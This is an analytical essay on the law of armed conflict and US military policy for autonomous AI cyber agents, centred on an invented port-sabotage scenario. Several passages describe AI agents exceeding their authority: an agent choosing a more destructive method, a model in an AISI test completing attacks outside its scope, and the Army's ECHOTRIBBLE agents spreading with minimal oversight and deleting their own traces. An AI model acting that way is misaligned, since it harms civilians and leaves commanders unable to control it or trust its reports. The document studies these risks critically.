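Suppose two enemy warships are refuelling in a commercial port, and a navy wants to keep them there for two days. One network runs the port's fuel pumps, cranes and a booking server, and merchant ships and neutral shipping firms also depend on it. The navy sends an AI agent into the network with orders to cut off the warships' fuel.

The controller for the pumps at the warships' berth is a fairly clear military objective, even if a civilian company owns it, because the enemy is using it to fuel warships. The booking server normally isn't a military objective, but it could become one if the enemy navy used it to arrange tugs for the warships. The neutral firms' reliance on the server would then matter only for proportionality, though their own computers would stay civilian. A separate body of law protects neutral states, and lawyers disagree about how it applies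 to data and servers. If the booking server had a backup in a neutral country, an agent that followed the connection would take the operation into that country.

Proportionality depends on facts outside the network. Delaying warships by two days gives a large military advantage if a convoy will pass the port tomorrow, but very little if the ships are waiting for repairs anyway. A late ferry would count for little against the attack, because inconvenience and lost income aren't usually considered civilian harm. A hospital whose generators use fuel from the same pumps would count heavily. The law doesn't specify how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify, so someone has to judge whether the harm would be excessive.

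| Question | What the commander needs to know before launch | What the agent could check alone |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the right controller? | The model and settings of the pumps at the warships' berth | Whether the controller fits that description |
| Is the enemy navy using it? | Where the warships are berthed | Delivery records, if they are accurate |
| Who else depends on it? | The fuel line's other customers | Network connections, but not pipes |
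| Is the delay worth the harm? | When the warships would sail, and what they would do | Almost nothing |
| Has anything changed since launch? | How quickly the intelligence goes out of date | Changes that are visible on the network |

An agent can plausibly answer the first question alone. Stuxnet could already recognise one arrangement of centrifuge controls without help. The agent is least able to judge whether the delay is worth the harm, because that depends on war plans, which no navy would want to load onto software that the enemy might capture.

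The commander can turn part of this judgement into a rule beforehand, for example by ordering the agent to stop if any other berth loses fuel. The agent would then apply a limit that a person had chosen. But the rule works only if the agent can detect the loss, and it might not if the port's staff record it on paper.

Intelligence also goes out of date while an agent waits. Suppose the port has a 5 per cent chance (an invented figure) each week of changing which customers the pumps supply. If the agent lies dormant for eight weeks before something triggers it, the commander's information has about a one-in-three chance of being wrong by then.

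The duty to call off an attack is the hardest to fulfil when the agent is out of contact. If a hospital ship takes over the berth an hour after launch, the commander may know but be unable to alert the agent, which could stop the attack but has no other way of finding out. The commander can reduce this risk by giving the agent a short expiry time. If the risk is still too high, he has to wait for a reliable link or choose another method.

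### Operations that may not count as attacks

These duties apply in full only to an "attack", which Article 49 of the Protocol defines as an act of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or defence. *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers, Lieber Institute, 2025) explains why this definition is hard to apply to cyber operations. An act counts as violent if one can reasonably expect it to injure people or damage objects. Cyber operations mostly affect data and seldom cause physical damage, and lawyers disagree about whether data is an object and whether a loss of function is damage.

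In the port, an agent that ran the pumps dry until they burned out would clearly be carrying out an attack. If it locked the operators out for two days without damaging the pumps, governments could disagree about whether that was an attack.

Pouw and Pijpers imagine two allied states that use the same AI malware against a common enemy. The malware chooses and exploits targets without human intervention and disables several military systems, but the effects spread to civilian systems, with severe consequences for the population. State A regards the operation as an attack and so has to apply all the targeting rules, while State B regards it as an ordinary military operation and considers itself bound only by a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians. Pouw and Pijpers warn that this difference may encourage states to design operations that stay just below the threshold of an attack.

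An agent can also cross the threshold by itself, because it chooses its method after launch. The navy might plan only to lock the operators out, decide that this isn't an attack, and skip the full checks. If the lockout failed and the agent burned out the pumps instead, it would carry out an attack nobody had assessed. A careful navy would therefore assess the most harmful method the agent could use, even if it expected a milder one.

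Most defensive actions raise none of these problems. An agent that isolates a controller on its own ship does no violence to the enemy, even if it badly misjudges the alarm. Striking back at the computer an intrusion came from can raise them, because intruders often route their attacks through other people's machines. The frigate's agent might disable a neutral shipping firm's server.

The frigate may not be at war. Pouw and Pijpers think most offensive cyber operations take place outside armed conflict, where human rights law and other peacetime rules apply. A serious counterattack in peacetime could be an unlawful use of force, perhaps against a country that had nothing to do with the intrusion. The legal case for letting an agent repair its own ship unsupervised is therefore much stronger than the case for letting it retaliate.

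### Whether the law should require human approval

Pouw and Pijpers doubt that AI causes most of the legal difficulties with cyber attacks. They trace many of these difficulties to vague terms in the law, such as "excessive" and "feasible", and others to the intangible nature of networks. Others, such as the opacity of a model's reasoning, arise wherever armed forces use AI. They consider it a strength that the law doesn't depend on any particular technology. But they expect AI to cause some problems of its own in offensive cyber operations, because an agent's speed and scale can greatly reduce or end human involvement. They describe their findings as preliminary.

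Someone who accepts this analysis could go further and argue that existing law is enough and no general duty of human approval is needed. If a commander has good reason to expect that an agent will stop only the warships' pumps, he can meet all three duties before launch, and approving each step would add nothing. Without such a reason, the attack is already unlawful. On this view, a duty of approval would either repeat existing law or forbid operations that harm no civilians. It might also give false comfort, since an officer who approves forty commands a minute isn't checking them.

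This argument's weakness is that it relies on the commander's own estimate of what he can foresee. "Feasible" is flexible, and a commander under pressure may decide he has done enough. If the agent then behaves in a way nobody predicted, he can say he didn't intend the harm and couldn't have expected it. States discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations have agreed that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, but that principle means little if nobody could have known what the weapon would do.

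Some legal scholars want states to vary the degree of human control with the context. An agent could work alone on a simple, isolated network where its target is easy to recognise. On a crowded network shared with civilians, a person would have to exercise some control in real time, because current software can't assess the wider situation well enough to apply the principles of distinction and proportionality. People would also have to decide whether to use force in self-defence and how much. The scholars add that human control has to be informed, which requires proper training and software that operators can understand, because operators will otherwise simply trust the machine.

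In the shared port, the two positions would probably lead to the same decision. A commander with a poor map of the network couldn't meet his existing duties without a way to communicate with the agent, and the scholars would ask for the same thing because the network is crowded. The positions differ when the link is unavailable and the commander is confident in his map. Existing law might then let him launch the agent, while a rule requiring real-time control on shared networks would forbid it. That rule would prevent harm when the commander is wrong, but it would also block a lawful attack when he is right. Nobody has published figures on how often commanders are wrong about an enemy's network, so the choice depends largely on how much one trusts their confidence.

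If control depends on context, someone also has to decide which context applies. A network that looks isolated may have a forgotten connection to a civilian contractor. That oversight would make the navy's map wrong and also lead the navy to allow the agent too much freedom.

Article 36 of the Protocol requires legal reviews of new weapons. Pouw and Pijpers ask whether such a review can deal adequately with a system that may behave differently afterwards. Lawyers could review each new version of an agent, but an agent that keeps learning during an operation has no fixed version to review.

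### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The best-known American policy on human control is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. According to the department's announcement of the 2023 version, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must also have been shown to work under realistic conditions.

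The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapon systems expressly excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The original directive (Department of Defense, 2012) also excluded cyber systems. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) drew attention to the exclusion when the new version came out. The directive would therefore cover a missile that selected a port's fuel pumps as its target by itself, but not an AI agent that stopped the same pumps through the network.

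The exclusion is well documented in the 2012 and 2023 versions, but the evidence on any later version is too weak to show whether it still holds. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described an update as pending in the summer of 2026, after a new presidential memorandum, and urged the department to tighten its definitions because "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning. Tech Jack Solutions reports that the memorandum set a deadline of about 3 September. It also says that an update has occurred, but concedes that its sources may be referring to an earlier revision.

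Although the directive excludes cyber tools, they are still subject to the law of armed conflict and to the orders for each operation, which are usually secret. *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026), an instruction from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), sets policy and procedures for testing cyber tools. It took effect on 15 July 2026 and replaces an instruction from 2022. Such tests could establish whether an agent reliably stops a given model of pump, but not who else is buying fuel from an enemy port.

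### "Imperfect alignment"

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, set the general direction in an AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He didn't define alignment, which usually means that an AI system does what its operators intend.

This claim is quantitative, but the memorandum gives no figures to support it. It is plausible for software that sorts log entries, because a wrong answer does little harm and a better version may arrive next month. It is much less plausible for an agent that can shut down a ship's propulsion or choose its own route through a port, and Hegseth didn't distinguish between such cases.

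The memorandum also listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to faster use of AI. It created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. The board could presumably waive some requirements in the instruction on testing cyber tools, but not the law of armed conflict. However, the department issued that instruction six months after the memorandum, which suggests it still sees a need for testing.

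Hegseth also wanted the newest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. This would help defenders keep up with attackers, but it would leave little time to find out how a new model behaves. In AISI's scope test, GPT-6 Astra often completed attacks outside its scope, while GPT-5.5 never did. A navy that trusted GPT-5.5 and replaced it with GPT-6 Astra within 30 days of the new model's release could have installed an agent that behaved very differently.

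The memorandum also ordered that, within 180 days, contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use", which would prevent suppliers from imposing their own limits on lawful military uses. The Trump administration had already shut Anthropic out of government systems after the company insisted on restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. OpenAI then agreed to run its models on classified networks. It cites similar red lines but relies on contract terms and technical safeguards to enforce them.

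Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the memorandum for measuring success by how fast the department adopts technology instead of by reliability or performance. This is slightly unfair, because Hegseth also asked for measures of "mission impact", but the public text sets no measure of how often a system errs. The memorandum also orders a review of funding for exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI. Exercises in which crews practise running a ship without its software might lose money, even though that practice would make an agent's mistakes less harmful.

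### The Navy's strategy

The Department of the Navy, which includes the Marine Corps, adopted Hegseth's trade-off in its Strategy to Weaponize Data and Artificial Intelligence. Acting Secretary Hung Cao signed the strategy, and the U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026) announced it on 14 July, effective immediately. The passage, quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy CTO*, repeats Hegseth's words about imperfect alignment and links them to a "wartime footing".

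The strategy is good evidence of what the Navy's leaders have ordered, but it isn't evidence that any ship's crew uses AI in this way or that the software works.

The Decoder reports that the Navy wants to run language models and agents on warships and with Marine units, and wants them to keep working when an enemy jams or cuts communications links. Sailors and Marines would build their own applications on top of them. The Navy aimed to begin deploying generative AI aboard ships by the end of December 2026, in the first quarter of U.S. fiscal year 2027. The published passages do not give any agent authority to isolate a controller or attack a network, and a language model that drafts maintenance reports would satisfy the plan.

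Cao also ordered an AI War Council by the same date. According to DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026), the council will prioritize uses of AI and "pre-authorize wartime modifications" to the rules on sharing data, classifying it and deploying AI. Deciding this in peacetime lets lawyers and engineers examine the rules without an attack under way. But the rules would change at the start of a war, when conditions are least like those in which the software was proven.

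Whether wider authority is right in wartime depends on the ship's situation, as in the invented example of the frigate's detector. A council ashore can't know that situation in advance, so it would do better to authorise a range of settings and let the captain choose among them.

The main measure of success is "mean time to effect", the time it takes to turn new data into a result in the field. The Navy's chief technology officer, Justin Fanelli, told GovCIO Media & Research that he wanted to shrink the loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting to "infinitesimally small numbers". He also said the Navy would judge projects by cost and operational effectiveness. Those measures matter because an agent that shut down the wrong controller within two seconds would still score well on speed.

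The strategy calls for doubling the number of qualified data and AI engineers by the last quarter of fiscal 2029, which ends almost three years after generative AI was due to start going to sea. MeriTalk reports that the Navy also planned to bring in at least five AI capabilities for its missions and to create an authoritative register of its AI products by the end of 2026. If an enemy found a flaw in one product, the Navy could use the register to find out which ships carried it.

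### Offensive tools for ships at sea

The Navy is looking for offensive cyber tools that sailors and Marines deployed far from home can use themselves. At a cybersecurity conference in Washington, its principal cyber advisor, Anne Marie Schumann, invited companies to offer such tools, according to ExecutiveGov. The detailed requirements are secret, and she didn't say publicly whether the tools should be autonomous.

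Such tools could reach targets by radio, including ones that aren't connected to the internet. This weakens Lanouette's 2016 argument that ships have too little bandwidth to gain anything from launching cyber attacks. A ship close to an enemy radar may be able to send malware into it directly, without a fast connection to anywhere else. However, the ship would have to transmit, which might give away its position.

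Forward units would no longer have to wait for help from a distant cyber team. They would still coordinate with US Cyber Command, but some target checks would presumably move to the ship. A commander at sea may know best which enemy radar matters, but is less likely than a headquarters to have lawyers and network analysts who can work out whether that radar shares a network with a civilian airport. An autonomous tool would make this lack of expertise more serious, because it could reach systems that nobody on the ship had considered.

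### The Army's agents

The US Army has said more than the Navy about AI agents for cyber operations, but its practice doesn't bind the Navy. In April 2026 Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington to develop agents for a few jobs, such as data engineering. It has since mapped out agents for every role in a network protection team. The command runs and defends networks, and attacks those of others.

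Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, told a conference on 12 October 2026 that "all work right now is safeguarded with a human in the loop". He described a gradual process in which staff watch how the agents perform, retrain them if necessary and then decide what they may do alone (MeriTalk, 2026).

This statement is the clearest public account of an American cyber command's practice, but it comes from the official in charge and nobody outside the command has checked it. It is also ambiguous. A human in the loop would approve each action beforehand, but Eubank said that teams of agents check in with human teams every day, and a daily check could only catch a harmful action after it happened.

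Widening an agent's autonomy step by step is a sensible way to learn how it handles ordinary work. If the agent completed 1,000 routine tasks without an error, its true error rate on such tasks would probably be below 0.3 per cent. That record would be little evidence of how the agent behaves when an enemy is deceiving it, so the Army would need to include deliberate attacks in the tests before each new step.

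Project Griffin is meant to go further by producing software that detects malicious activity on the Army's part of the military network and responds to it. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber advisor, said at the same conference that more than 100 companies had applied and that the Army would announce awards to two of them on 16 October. He described software that would respond either on its own, within limits set by a human operator, or together with the operator.

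This resembles an arrangement where a captain sets limits before an attack and the agent acts within them. It means the Army intends to move beyond requiring approval for every action, which doesn't contradict Eubank's description of current work. An award would show that the Army found a proposal convincing, but it wouldn't show that the software can tell an intrusion from a fault. The networks involved also consist mainly of ordinary computers, where a wrong response would do less harm than in a warship's machinery.

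Army Cyber Command's ECHOTRIBBLE project, by contrast, requires its agent to "operate with minimal human oversight", according to a project page described by Help Net Security. Help Net Security also describes documents for potential contractors, which The Intercept uncovered. The project is mainly for offensive missions. Neutralising a target can mean disabling it temporarily or permanently, or deleting it.

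Operators could still decide what and where to attack by setting initial triggers. In one scenario, however, an agent on a laptop finds other possible targets on the same network by itself and makes copies suited to an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows computer. If this happened in the shared port, the copies could reach other people's computers even if the trigger named only the pump operator's laptop. Experts told The Intercept that the agents might also pass through civilian networks, such as a water company's, on the way to a target.

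The agents are supposed to report back as little as possible and delete themselves afterwards, which makes sense for spying and sabotage. But a commander who hears little from an agent will seldom learn that he should call it off, and deletion could destroy the records that investigators would need if civilians were harmed. The Army could keep a log that survives the agent, though the enemy might find it.

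Army Cyber Command promises a human in the loop today, but it is asking contractors for ECHOTRIBBLE, a weapon that would need very little human involvement. This doesn't prove that Eubank's statement was false. The documents describe a tool the Army wants, and it isn't publicly known whether a working version exists. "Minimal" oversight could also include a careful decision before launch. The command didn't answer The Intercept's questions about how it would prevent unintended damage.

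### Britain, NATO and China

Britain's ARCD programme had "Full Auto" cyber defence as a research goal, but this did not give captains permission to let an agent run a ship's controls. The warning about side effects in NATO's 2020 doctrine also applies to the shared port. According to a French admiral responsible for the alliance's digital transformation, NATO members already use AI at sea to track tankers carrying Russian oil despite sanctions. But finding a tanker is a detection task, and does not show how much authority NATO would give a cyber agent.

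The evidence on China comes mostly from what its armed forces buy. According to The Decoder, researchers at Georgetown University analysed thousands of public procurement requests from the People's Liberation Army and found that it is testing AI for cyber defence and for tracking ships, among other uses. A request for a cyber defence system doesn't show whether an officer has to approve the system's actions.

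This gap matters because American officials often justify speed by what opponents might do. Pugh argued that hostile actors may use AI whatever rules the United States adopts, so American defenders need the same technology. That is a good reason to give defenders AI tools, but it would justify removing human approval only if approval made the defence worse, which depends little on an opponent's rules. If China let its agents attack without approval, American ships might face faster attacks, but a false alarm in a chilled-water plant would do them just as much harm as before.
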